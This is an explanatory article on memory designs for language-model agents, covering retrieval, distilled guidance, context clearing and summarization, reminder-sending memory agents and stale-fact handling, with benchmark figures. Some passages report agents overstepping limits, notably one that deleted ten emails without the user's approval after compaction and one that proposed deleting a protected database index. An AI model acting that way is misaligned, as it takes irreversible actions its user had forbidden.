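# Memory types for language-model agents: retrieval, reflective guidance and test-time learning, and the failures each addresses

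## Agents, memory and the failures in question

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a large language model choose and operate software tools, such as a web search, a database query, a file editor or a payment system. Companies use these agents to answer customers, write code and research questions. An agent's memory is whatever carries information from one point in its work to a later one, especially from a finished task to the next. A language model has no such memory of its own once training ends, so an agent that has handled a thousand refunds starts the next one exactly as it started the first, unless the program around the model has saved information from earlier ones.

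An agent can retain something from earlier work in three main ways. It can search records of that work (retrieval), read advice distilled from it (reflective guidance), or change while in use (test-time learning). Each helps with some failures but not others, so evaluating any of them has to start with how agents fail.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. The model first receives a text that describes the available tools, states any rules and gives the user's request. It responds with some reasoning and, usually, a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next step, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a step limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, divide each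 turn into consulting memory, planning, using a tool and observing the result. They also note a drawback of the loop, which is that the model has to read whatever the previous step produced.

A trajectory is the full record of one task, including the request, the model's reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the outcome. Nearly everything in an agent's memory starts as a trajectory or part of one.

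The context is the text that the model can read when it writes its next step. It has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it fills up fast. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) limited their test agents to 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. A single query to a customer database could return over 200 cases, which the agent then had to copy out as input for the next tool. Some models now accept a million tokens, but *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) notes that contexts of that size cost a lot to process and are hard to search precisely, and that irrelevant history in them makes the model's behaviour unstable.

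The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed while the agent works. So when a task ends and the program clears the context, the model retains nothing from the task.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop and its memory as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

At step *t* the model π, with weights θ, picks an action *a* based on the new input *x*, what the read operation *R* finds in the memory *M*, and the current goals *g*. The update operation *U* then revises the memory using the input, the action, the environment's response *o* and any signal of success *r*. Du argues that in a well-designed system, *U* summarizes, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes, as well as appending. Because the memory affects each action and the action affects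 the next update, one bad write can spoil many later steps.

### A refund agreed last week

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent with tools that look up orders, check proposed refunds against the shop's policy, and pay refunds. Last week a customer reported that a $180 coffee machine had arrived with a cracked water tank. The agent and the customer agreed on a partial refund of $60, to be paid once the customer sent a photo. Today the customer sends the photo with the message "Please pay the refund we agreed."

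The message doesn't include an amount. The refund tool also rejects any refund unless the agent has already run the policy check in the same session, a requirement missing from the tool's description. The agent ran into this on Monday with a different customer, and the refund went through after it ran the check and tried again.

To run correctly today, the agent therefore needs one fact ($60) and one procedure (check, then refund). Neither is in today's request or the model's weights.

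### The three types of memory

Retrieval memory stores records of earlier work and searches them when a new task comes in. The program might cut last week's conversation into short passages, or have a model extract facts from it, and save the result in a database. When the customer writes today, a search compares the message with the stored entries, by meaning or by shared words, and copies the best few matches into the context. If the search works, the model reads something like "partial refund of $60 agreed, pending photo" before it takes its first step. Some papers call this long-context memory, a slightly misleading name because the records can be outside the context most of the time.

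Guidance memory, which some papers call meta-guidance memory, holds advice. After a task, a model reads the trajectory, works out what went well or badly, and writes down a general lesson. Monday's rejection might yield "Run the policy check before any refund." Because the lesson doesn't include the customer, amount or date, it applies to new refunds, but the agent cannot recover the $60 from it.

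Test-time learning changes the agent itself based on the tasks it handles at test time, the period after training when it is in use. It can change stored text, the agent's standing instructions or the model's weights. To change the weights, the program would score a batch of refund attempts and adjust the model to make attempts that begin with the policy check more likely. The agent would then no longer need a note about the check in its context, but it would still lack information about what this customer agreed to.

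In Du's equations, retrieval memory can use a simple *U* that stores records, but it then depends on *R* to find the right one. In guidance memory, *U* is the difficult part because it has to turn a long trajectory into a true and useful sentence. Updating the weights changes θ, which the other two types of memory do not change.

The types overlap because they are named for different properties. "Retrieval" refers to how information reaches the model, "guidance" to what kind of information it is, and "test-time" to when the agent changes. An agent that rewrites its own advice after every task has guidance memory and learns at test time. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares the three in one experiment. The system it describes stores summaries of past searches and also retrains one of its models as questions come in.

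### Where a memory sits and what it contains

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating the form a memory takes with what the memory is for. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A memory can take the form of readable text, model weights or the model's internal activations, though activations matter little for the systems considered here. Readable text can sit in the context or in an external store. The paper also distinguishes three kinds of content by purpose: facts about users and the world, experience of how to solve problems, and the working state of the current task.

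Any content can in principle be stored in any place. The $60 could be in the context if someone pasted in last week's chat, in a database row, or in the weights if the model was trained on the chat. The weights would be a bad place for it because nobody could read the figure from them, correct it if the customer later accepted a different sum, or delete it on request. The rule about the policy check could be stored in the same three places, but the weights are a more reasonable choice for it because it applies to every refund and doesn't name anyone.

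What a memory contains is easily confused with where it is stored, as an objection by Qiao and colleagues shows. They argue that long-context memory mostly records results, whereas a research agent needs to know how someone obtained them, including which searches worked and which attempts failed. This is a fair complaint about content, but it doesn't count against external stores, which can hold procedures just as well as facts. Their own system keeps summaries of successful and failed searches in an external store.

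Papers also borrow terms from psychology. An episodic memory is a record of one event, a semantic memory is a general fact, and consolidation turns episodic memories into semantic ones. In Du's example, an agent at a returns desk might, after hundreds of individual requests, arrive at the rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, treats these terms as useful distinctions rather than storage technologies, which seems right, since the term "episodic memory" doesn't specify where a system stores its episodes.

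### Six kinds of failure

Suppose the customer asks at the start for the refund as store credit. Thirty messages later, after a long order history and some discussion of the photo, the agent pays it to a credit card. The agent has lost track of the current task because its execution state no longer includes the customer's request. Execution state means the requirements, results and failed attempts the agent has to keep in view until the task is over. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that this happens either because the text is gone, when the history outgrew the context or a summary dropped the detail, or because the model overlooks text that is still there. In one of their cases, a user rules out any change to the payments section of a database, and the agent later proposes deleting an index there during cleanup, although the instruction is still in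 the history.

The $60 came up in an earlier task and does not appear in today's conversation. An agent that lacks it will either ask the customer again or make up a number. This can happen even if the agent has a memory system. *MemTrace* (2026) lists four points at which a fact can go missing: the system never wrote it down, a later update damaged it, a cleanup deleted it, or the search failed to return it. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this dependence on earlier sessions with 400 requests that leave out values the agent needs for a tool call and can find only in those sessions. Experts checked a sample of 200 and judged that 91.3% were impossible to complete from the request alone.

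Now suppose that two days ago the customer phoned, and a human colleague raised the offer to $75. The agent's store still lists $60, or lists both amounts, and the agent acts on the outdated fact and pays $60. Du warns that stale recall can be worse than none. In this case, an agent with no record would probably have asked. The error also occurs when the agent has the newer information in context. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle objects in household-like settings, includes an analysis of 400 failed episodes in which GPT-5.4-mini had its full history in context. In three of the four task families, the main error was behaviour that conflicted with earlier evidence, such as relying on an object's old location or ignoring a correction.

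On Monday the agent called the refund tool before considering policy. This was bad planning because, although the agent did not know the rule, it had a policy-check tool on its list, and running a check is easier than recovering a refund. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026), a model labelled every failed run of four representative language models, and the most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order. The paper attributes this to overconfidence with tools that change something.

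If an agent makes a mistaken call on Monday and the same call in the same order on Tuesday, it is repeating a mistake. The two errors may need different remedies, because a better planner would avoid both, while memory of Monday can help only from Tuesday on. Agents also repeat mistakes within a single task. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) examined 104 failures in 204 runs and describe planners that repeatedly issue the same failed sub-task. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents on unreliable tools and found that in 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent used tools heavily after the first error but never recovered.

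In the last kind of failure, the agent retrieves the right memory but doesn't use it. For example, the line "partial refund of $60 agreed" is in the context, but the agent refunds $180 because that is the price in the order record. This resembles the overlooked store-credit request, except that the information comes from an earlier task, so the memory system had to retrieve it first.

Estimates of how often this happens differ a great deal. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations, under nine combinations of storage and search. The system failed to retrieve enough information on 11 to 46% of the questions. On only 4 to 8% did it retrieve relevant information and still answer wrongly. The tool-call test by Shen and colleagues suggests a larger problem. They scored how well the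 agent filled in the tool's arguments, on a scale to 100 that penalizes both missing and wrong values. The agent scored about 31 with ordinary search, and only about 54 when given the correct memories directly.

Shen and colleagues conclude that search is the main obstacle, and the 23-point gain supports them, but better search cannot recover the remaining 46 points. Answering a question about what was agreed seems much easier than turning the agreement into a correct tool call that nobody has spelled out. Part of the difference between the two studies' results must also come from the models, since Shen and colleagues used the older Qwen2.5 family, but we cannot tell from these studies how much.

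### What failed runs look like

The six kinds come from asking what memory could do. Other researchers instead read failed trajectories and label whatever they find. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, did this for 170 failed runs in 11 settings, including retail support, cloud-service incidents and open-ended web tasks. Annotators marked every misstep in a run, identified the critical one (the first from which the agent never recovered), and gave the run one label, for that step. On a sample of 30 runs, three annotators agreed closely (a mean κ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

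The counts below are calculated from the percentages Barke and colleagues report for each group of settings. They total 169 because the percentages for one group add up to less than 100%. The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions, since Barke and colleagues did not sort failures by what memory could fix.

| What went wrong at the critical step | Runs | Nearest of the six kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
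| Misread a tool's output | 52 | Losing track of the current task, at a stretch |
| Departed from instructions or from the plan | 41 | Losing track of the current task, or not using what it holds |
| Lacked information the user had not given | 21 | Lacking an earlier fact, if an earlier task contained it |
| Invented, altered or dropped information | 17 | Lacking an earlier fact, in some cases |
| Misunderstood the goal and planned for the wrong one | 13 | Planning badly |
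| Ran into a safety policy or access restriction | 10 | None |
| Could not reach a service | 8 | None |
| Had no tool for the request | 6 | None |
| Made a malformed tool call | 1 | Repeating a mistake, if it had happened before |

Memory of any type is a poor match for the biggest category of failures. An agent that wrongly counts 11 T-shirts in a list already has the list. Memory looks more promising for the retail runs, which are the closest to the coffee machine example. In 13 of the 39 retail runs, the agent lacked information when it needed it. Memory could have helped only if someone had supplied that information before.

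No type of memory would have turned the 24 runs at the bottom of the table, about one in seven, into successes. An agent can't refund the $60 if the payment service is down or the shop never gave it a refund tool, whatever records or lessons it has stored. Memory could still reduce the fruitless further calls that make up many failed runs in *Beyond Function Calling*. A note such as "after two timeouts, hand the case to a person" would help with this, though the customer would still be waiting for the money.

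Song and colleagues examined 142 failed runs, totalling 3,656 turns between agent and environment, from five benchmarks covering airline bookings, retail orders, file operations, customer records and medical records. They labelled each run by the first sub-task that went wrong. Their table lists 53 failures for GPT-4.1. In 16, the agent failed to find the information it needed or lost its place in the environment. In 25, it had the information but handled it wrongly, by miscalculating, breaking a rule or ignoring an instruction. In the remaining 12, it ran out of turns or tokens.

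They then took failures from the middle group and gave the model only the operation it had failed, such as averaging a list of times. It consistently got the answer right. It also applied the airline's rules correctly when it saw them in isolation. The model had the ability, but the clutter of a working context interfered with it. This is a concern for anyone trying to fix agents by adding memory, because retrieved records and written advice add more text to the same context.

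Song and colleagues changed the tools instead of adding memory. The medical-records tool, for example, returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often assumed it was complete. Once the tool also reported how many records existed, these failures fell from ten to zero, though four runs now read so much that they exhausted their budget. Across the five benchmarks, mistakes in processing tool output fell from 14 to 6 after the tools began to return sorted lists and ready-made calculations. Rule violations in the airline tasks stayed at three, even though the tools now rejected forbidden changes, much as the refund tool does. An agent with guidance memory might have learned from the same medical failures to check whether the record is complete, but fixing the tool was more direct and worked from the first task.

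Barke and colleagues used GPT-4o for their retail runs, and Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. These models are all far behind those of late 2026, so the failure rates have probably changed more than the kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues studied over 3,100 trajectories from newer models (GPT-5 variants and Claude 4). They used a language model to annotate the trajectories, after checking it against a human on 40 runs. They attribute 27.5% of failures to a group that combines memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. A false assumption, such as taking for granted that every database table has a creation date, need not involve memory, so the share of failures due to memory is presumably lower.

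All three studies also label each trajectory separately. If an agent breaks the same rule on Monday and Thursday, the labels record two failures but don't mark the second as a repeat. If it uses an amount that was correct last week but is now out of date, they record only a wrong argument. To identify these failures, researchers need a task stream, in which whatever the agent stores after one task is available for the next. They also need a no-memory baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with nothing carried over.

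## Keeping track of tool calls within one task

"Remembering past tool interactions" can mean that an agent recalls a tool call from its current task, such as a refund attempt that failed ten messages ago, or one from a task that ended last week. The claim that such recall matters more than planning could be about either.

Within a task, an agent has to recall execution state, such as the customer's request for store credit. This information is in the context now or was there until recently, and the difficulty is mostly getting it to affect the right step. Recall across tasks, by contrast, has to bring back information that the program has already cleared from the context, for example by searching transcripts of earlier tasks.

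### Losing track of text that is still there

Tool results take up most of an agent's context. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that they made up over 85% of the text by the end of a run in the search agents it studied. The paper also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text when it writes the next word. At the start of a reasoning step, the model's earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention, and all the tool results together received 25.6%. The newest result got about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but these figures suggest that a result has little effect after a few turns unless the model has mentioned it in its reasoning.

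Failed attempts also accumulate in the context. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four open-weight models hard research questions. Long before the context was full, the models often gave up or offered a wrong answer that they marked as uncertain. GLM-4.7, the model analysed most closely, did this more often when more of its earlier steps had been fruitless, even among runs of similar length. Hard questions could explain both the fruitless steps and the giving up, but the models also gave up on questions they usually answered correctly. Prompts to keep searching barely helped. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs in one of these ways without the prompts and 57.8% with them.

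### What truncating, clearing and summarizing discard

A program can shorten the context in several ways. Truncation drops the oldest text, regardless of what it contains. Clearing, also called masking, replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and a record of each call. A version called discard-all removes the calls too. Summarizing, or compaction, has a model rewrite the history in a much shorter form.

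These methods can lose different information. Truncation can delete the customer's request for store credit. Clearing keeps the request but deletes the order history, which the agent can look up again. But some tool calls aren't safe to repeat. For example, an agent shouldn't repeat a payment to find out whether the first one went through. A summary might lose the request, the order history or both, and it's hard to predict which.

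*Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives a worked example in which an agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, and a 2,783-token summary then replaced its history. The summary contained all three of the main facts checked, but none of the three table entries. He chose the table entries expecting them to be lost, so the example shows the risk but not how common it is.

Losing an instruction is more serious, because the agent has no tool for looking it up. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first, but after a summary replaced the history and the user asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. On one of the paper's test sets, at most 28.6% of such constraints survived summarization.

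*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar loss with frontier agents. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first summary and about two were missing after the tenth. Even so, no other compaction strategy, including one that also saved the full history to a file, consistently beat the default summaries on long benchmarks. The paper notes that in real sessions, much of the context consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else. Benchmark scores may therefore understate the damage.

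### A second model that sends reminders

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, try to bring execution state back just before the agent needs it. They leave the working agent as it is and run a second model, the memory agent, beside it. The memory agent runs at the first step and then at a fixed interval, which in their tests meant every step. Each time, it reads the task description *x*, a window *w* of recent messages (eight in the tests), and its own notes, the bank *B*. It then makes two decisions, written here as *E* (edit) and *S* (send):

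$$B_t = E(B_{t-1},\; w_t,\; x)$$

$$i_t = S(B_t,\; w_t,\; x)$$

The first decision is how to edit the bank, which has three parts:

- Status is the memory agent's private view of progress and open problems, which the working agent never sees.
- Knowledge consists of facts that should stay true during the task, such as requirements, file paths and verified details about the user.
- Procedures record what the agent tried and what happened.

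The memory agent can update the status, save an entry to either of the other parts, or delete an entry. It doesn't rewrite the whole bank, so entries it leaves alone keep their exact wording, unlike the contents of a repeatedly rewritten summary.

The second decision, *i*, is whether to send the working agent a short reminder, which is included only in its next call. In Du's equations, the first decision corresponds to the update *U*, and the second replaces the read operation *R* and can return nothing.

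For the coffee machine refund, the bank might contain "customer wants store credit" as knowledge and "refund tool rejected a call made before the policy check" as a procedure. The memory agent would ideally send nothing while the working agent looked up the order, then send the store credit entry when the conversation turned to payment. Wu and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an airline customer claimed Gold status although the working agent's lookup had returned an ordinary membership. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no memory agent, whereas in the run with one, the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified record.

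They tested the system on two benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent works on tasks on the command line, and hidden tests check the outcome. In tau2-Bench, an agent handles airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent, the success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 55.0% to 61.8% on tau2-Bench. With Opus 4.6 in both roles, the gains were smaller, from 43.5% to 45.9% and from 66.2% to 68.7%.

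### Memory or extra computation

The memory agent has a strong model look at the task again at every step, which might help even if the agent stored nothing. Wu and colleagues tested several variants on tau2-Bench that provide some evidence on this. The table gives the number of tasks each variant solved, calculated from their percentages. The full system solved two fewer tasks here than in the main result because they report two different retail scores for it.

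| Set-up | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 114) | Telecom (of 114) | All (of 278) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| With the full memory agent | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| Reminder forced at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| Optional reminders, no bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |
| Mem0, a general retrieval system | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 |
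| Opus 4.6 alone | 38 | 74 | 72 | 184 |

The full system solved 17 more tasks than Sonnet alone, and the version with no bank solved 16 more, so nearly all of the overall gain on this test was possible without stored memory. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that counts the three domains equally, on which the full system leads the version without the bank by 64.3% to 61.0%. That lead depends heavily on the 50 airline tasks, where the bank seems to have helped. In telecom, the version without the bank solved ten more tasks. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per set-up, so some of these differences could be chance.

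The version with no bank still read the last eight messages and could repeat something from them, so it involved a little recall, but it had no record of earlier steps. Its score is stronger evidence that well-timed reminders help than that the bank does.

The variants also never gave Sonnet the same amount of extra computation without a stronger model's help, for instance by having it check each of its own steps. On tau2-Bench, Opus alone solved 184 tasks, so anyone willing to pay for Opus at every step would do better to have it do the tasks itself. The memory agent compared better with Opus on Terminal-Bench, where Sonnet with reminders solved 39 of 85 tasks and Opus alone solved 37. A record of failed attempts also seems more useful in Terminal-Bench's long debugging sessions, but Wu and colleagues ran the variants only on tau2-Bench.

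Another experiment suggests that the memory agent doesn't have to be the stronger model. Wu and colleagues paired a working agent of 122 billion parameters with a memory agent of 27 billion. Before training, the memory agent slightly lowered the score on a set of command-line tasks. After training on such tasks, it raised the working agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

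### When a larger memory did worse

An earlier result appears to conflict with this. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. They gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse.

"Memory" here means how much recent history the model could read before truncation removed the rest. All the agents also had a scratchpad and two databases with no set size limit, and used these about equally. The result is therefore about raw history, whereas Wu and colleagues' system adds short, selected reminders, so both findings could be true. The Vending-Bench comparison is also weak evidence by itself because it tested one small and now old model, with five runs per setting and large differences between runs.

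Backlund and Petersson also asked whether a full context caused the collapses in their longer runs. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped, and they concluded that memory limits did not cause the collapses. The result counts against a simple link between collapse and growing context length. It doesn't rule out truncation as a cause, because seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after the memory had filled and old text was already dropping out.

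In the transcripts, agents assumed a delivery had arrived on the morning of its due date, failed to stock the machine, and went off on a tangent from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. The model also wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never retrieved them. Unprompted reminders might help with such neglected notes, because the working agent wouldn't have to look them up itself.

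### Clearing old results on longer tasks

Old tool results may mostly get in the way, so removing them should save money and might improve an agent's work. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Clearing all but the last ten turns' results roughly halved the cost in four of five set-ups, and summarizing saved about as much. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 53.4% of the problems with its full history, 54.8% with clearing and 53.8% with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode did worse with less history, solving 40.4% with its full history, 36.4% with clearing and 31.4% with summaries.

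Summaries also made some runs about 15% longer. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that the summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The same effect could help a search agent that gives up too early.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, and that adding a tool for keeping notes in files raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate web search test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84%. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores or the number of tasks, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the percentages are.

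Results on BrowseComp are easier to compare. Discard-all added 10.58 points for the search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) scored 75.9 by clearing older tool results as it went and discarding everything if the context still exceeded 32,000 tokens, which worked better than discard-all alone. In late 2026, *Jais 3* (2026) still used discard-all, at 95,000 tokens, for its BrowseComp score, and Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for its newest models, still included clearing.

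These gains also come with extra computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes context management as a way to use more computation on a question, because it makes room for more steps. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) likens discard-all to a series of fresh attempts, and the ranking of the methods it tested closely followed the number of steps they took. In the study by Xia and colleagues, discarding old results raised Qwen3.5-397B's BrowseComp score from 35.0% to 44.6% and its average number of tool calls from 21.7 to 40.8.

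Xia and colleagues then let the ordinary agent try each question up to eight times and took a majority vote among its confident answers. With the same number of tool calls, this matched or beat the best context-management method on the benchmark where agents seldom gave up. The best context-management method did better on the two benchmarks where agents often gave up, so clearing away failed attempts seems to help beyond allowing extra steps.

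How much clearing old tool results helps depends on the model and the search tool. When Zhang and colleagues cleared results older than five turns, the effect ranged from a gain of 11.7 points to a loss of 4.8. The largest gain came from a mid-sized model with a good search tool, where clearing corrected about three wrong answers for each right answer it turned wrong. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B on the same questions, the two numbers were about equal. These runs kept all error messages. When Zhang and colleagues cleared those too in a smaller test, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for one model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for another.

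### Which failures within-task recall can fix

Within-task recall is best suited to keeping an agent from losing track of the current task, as when it forgets about store credit. It can also stop the agent from repeating a failed call, if the record of the failure survives, and from acting on a fact the customer has since corrected in the same conversation. A reminder just before a decision may help the agent use a memory that another system retrieved, though the agent can ignore the reminder too.

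Keeping track of tool calls does little to prevent bad planning, since the agent made its first refund call on Monday before there was any failure to recall. Wu and colleagues' memory agent might have pointed out the policy check anyway, but that advice would have come from a second model. Because the record ends with the task, it also can't supply the $60 agreed last week, correct that figure after a phone call the agent never saw, or carry Monday's rejection over to Tuesday's customer.

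## Retrieving records of past tasks

When the customer with the cracked coffee machine comes back a week later, the program has to retrieve the agreed amount, $60, from storage. It may have stored whole transcripts, passages from them, or facts that a model extracted. These designs all work tolerably well while a fact stays the same, and they differ most when the fact changes.

### Replay and search

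The simplest design, full replay, stores every transcript and puts them all into the context, oldest first, at the start of each new task. It has no search step that could miss a relevant transcript, and the order shows which of two conflicting amounts came later. But the model has to read the entire history at every step, and a busy shop's history soon outgrows any context window.

Most systems search instead. An embedding model converts each stored passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program converts the new request in the same way and compares its vector *q* with each stored vector *m* by their cosine similarity:

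$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program then copies the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the context. An older method, BM25, scores shared words instead and gives rare words more weight. Both methods measure how well a record matches the request, and neither accounts for the record's age.

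### Why similarity cannot tell old from new

Suppose the shop needs to send a customer, Mrs Petrie, a new water tank. She gave one address in March and another in October, after moving house, and the store contains both. The vectors below are invented and have only three numbers each. Roughly, the first is how much the text concerns deliveries, the second how much it concerns Mrs Petrie, and the third which street it mentions. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such readable meanings.)

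| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request: "Where do Mrs Petrie's parcels go?" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| March: "Mrs Petrie's parcels go to 12 Mill Lane" | (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.950 |
| October: "Mrs Petrie now lives at 48 Station Road" | (0.7, 0.6, −0.3) | 0.949 |
| May: "Mrs Petrie asked for an invoice" | (0.1, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.539 |

For the March record, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.94. The request's vector has length 1 and the record's has length 0.990, so the score is 0.950. The same calculation for October gives 0.92 / 0.970 = 0.949.

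The search ranks the invoice well below both addresses but barely separates the addresses from each other. They differ mainly in the third number, which the formula multiplies by zero because the request doesn't mention a street. The old address scores 0.001 higher because of its wording. A request that put more weight on the customer's name, say (0.6, 0.8, 0), would score 0.889 against the old address and 0.928 against the new one. The right address would then rank first, but not because it is newer.

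*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested embedding search on 468 real facts that had changed at least once, such as which team a cyclist rides for, with every version in the store. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Since most facts had about two versions, choosing one at random would have done about as well.

A program that treats very similar records as versions of one fact still can't reliably use similarity to tell an update from a harmless rewording. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that contradictions were on average more similar to the original record than rewordings were. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence.

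### Overwriting facts when they change

Another approach is to resolve the conflict when the new fact arrives, so that the search never has to. Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to an agent, originally did this. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe three steps:

1. After each exchange, a model reads the new messages together with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them. It lists the facts worth keeping.
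2. For each fact, an embedding search finds the ten most similar memories in the store.
3. The model compares the new fact with those memories. It then adds the fact, updates an existing memory, deletes one that the new fact contradicts, or leaves the store alone.

When Mrs Petrie gives her new address, the search should return the Mill Lane record, and the model should delete or replace it. In Du's notation, the design moves work from the read operation *R* to the update operation *U*.

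All of this depends on recognizing that two statements concern the same fact. Murshed tested how shortened names affect this. When every statement gave a person's full name, a program that matched names exactly and overwrote the old version put the current fact first for 97.2% of the questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 16.9%. Matching by embedding similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. With the short forms, a matcher that compared the spelling of names with a list of known ones reached 71.4%, and also applying it to the question raised this to 83.1%. None of these matchers would catch phrases that customers use, such as "my new place" and "the flat".

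A wrong overwrite also destroys information. Mem0's 2025 design overwrote stored facts, and the company's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that these updates sometimes erased details that mattered later. Since April 2026, the system has only added facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both cities, and its search ranks current information higher, according to Mem0's documentation.

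In the company's own tests, the version that keeps old facts raised accuracy on questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, a standard question set, from 79.5% to 93.6%. That version also changed how the system searches and what it extracts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to keeping old facts. On a harder test with histories of a million tokens, the system scored lowest on questions involving contradictions, at 35.7%.

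Murshed tested an old and a new release of Mem0 on 150 changed facts, with a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, answering from what each release returned. The model was right 72.0% of the time with the old release and 62.7% with the new one. It scored 57.3% with plain embedding search over all the statements and 100% with overwriting and perfect matching. The company's own scores don't directly conflict with these results because they come from its hosted platform, which includes improvements missing from the open-source version.

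### Showing the dates

Keeping both addresses may be fine if the agent can see which is newer. The best evidence on keeping old versions comes from two set-ups that Murshed built to return the same statement as each other in first place for each of 468 questions. One set-up had overwritten the older versions, while the other had kept them, so they filled some of the four remaining places in the results. With the old versions present, the share of correct answers fell from 97.9% to 68.4% for GLM-4.6 and from 98.3% to 32.7% for Qwen2.5.

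So a system can rank the right record first and still mislead the agent with the second. But when Murshed added the year to each statement, Qwen2.5 scored 98.3% whether the store kept old versions or overwrote them, and GLM-4.6 scored only 1.5 points lower when they were kept. For these questions, adding dates worked nearly as well as overwriting and didn't require matching new facts to old ones, though it does require reliable dates.

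Neither release of the memory system Mem0 returned a date showing when a fact was valid. Graphiti, an open-source system that stores facts as a network, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. Ranking the valid facts first raised the model's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

### Linked notes and hybrids

Some designs add structure to each record. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. It stores each interaction as a note that contains the original text and its time. A model adds keywords, tags and a short description. The note also holds a list of links to other notes and an embedding of the original text, keywords, tags and description.

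When a new note comes in, A-Mem finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and has a model decide which of them to link to it. The model can also rewrite the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions, a step called memory evolution in the paper. When the Station Road note is added, the model could change the Mill Lane note's description to say that it is a former address, but the original text would stay in the store. A-Mem also ranks notes by cosine similarity when answering a request, so the two addresses would still score almost the same unless the description or the date separates them.

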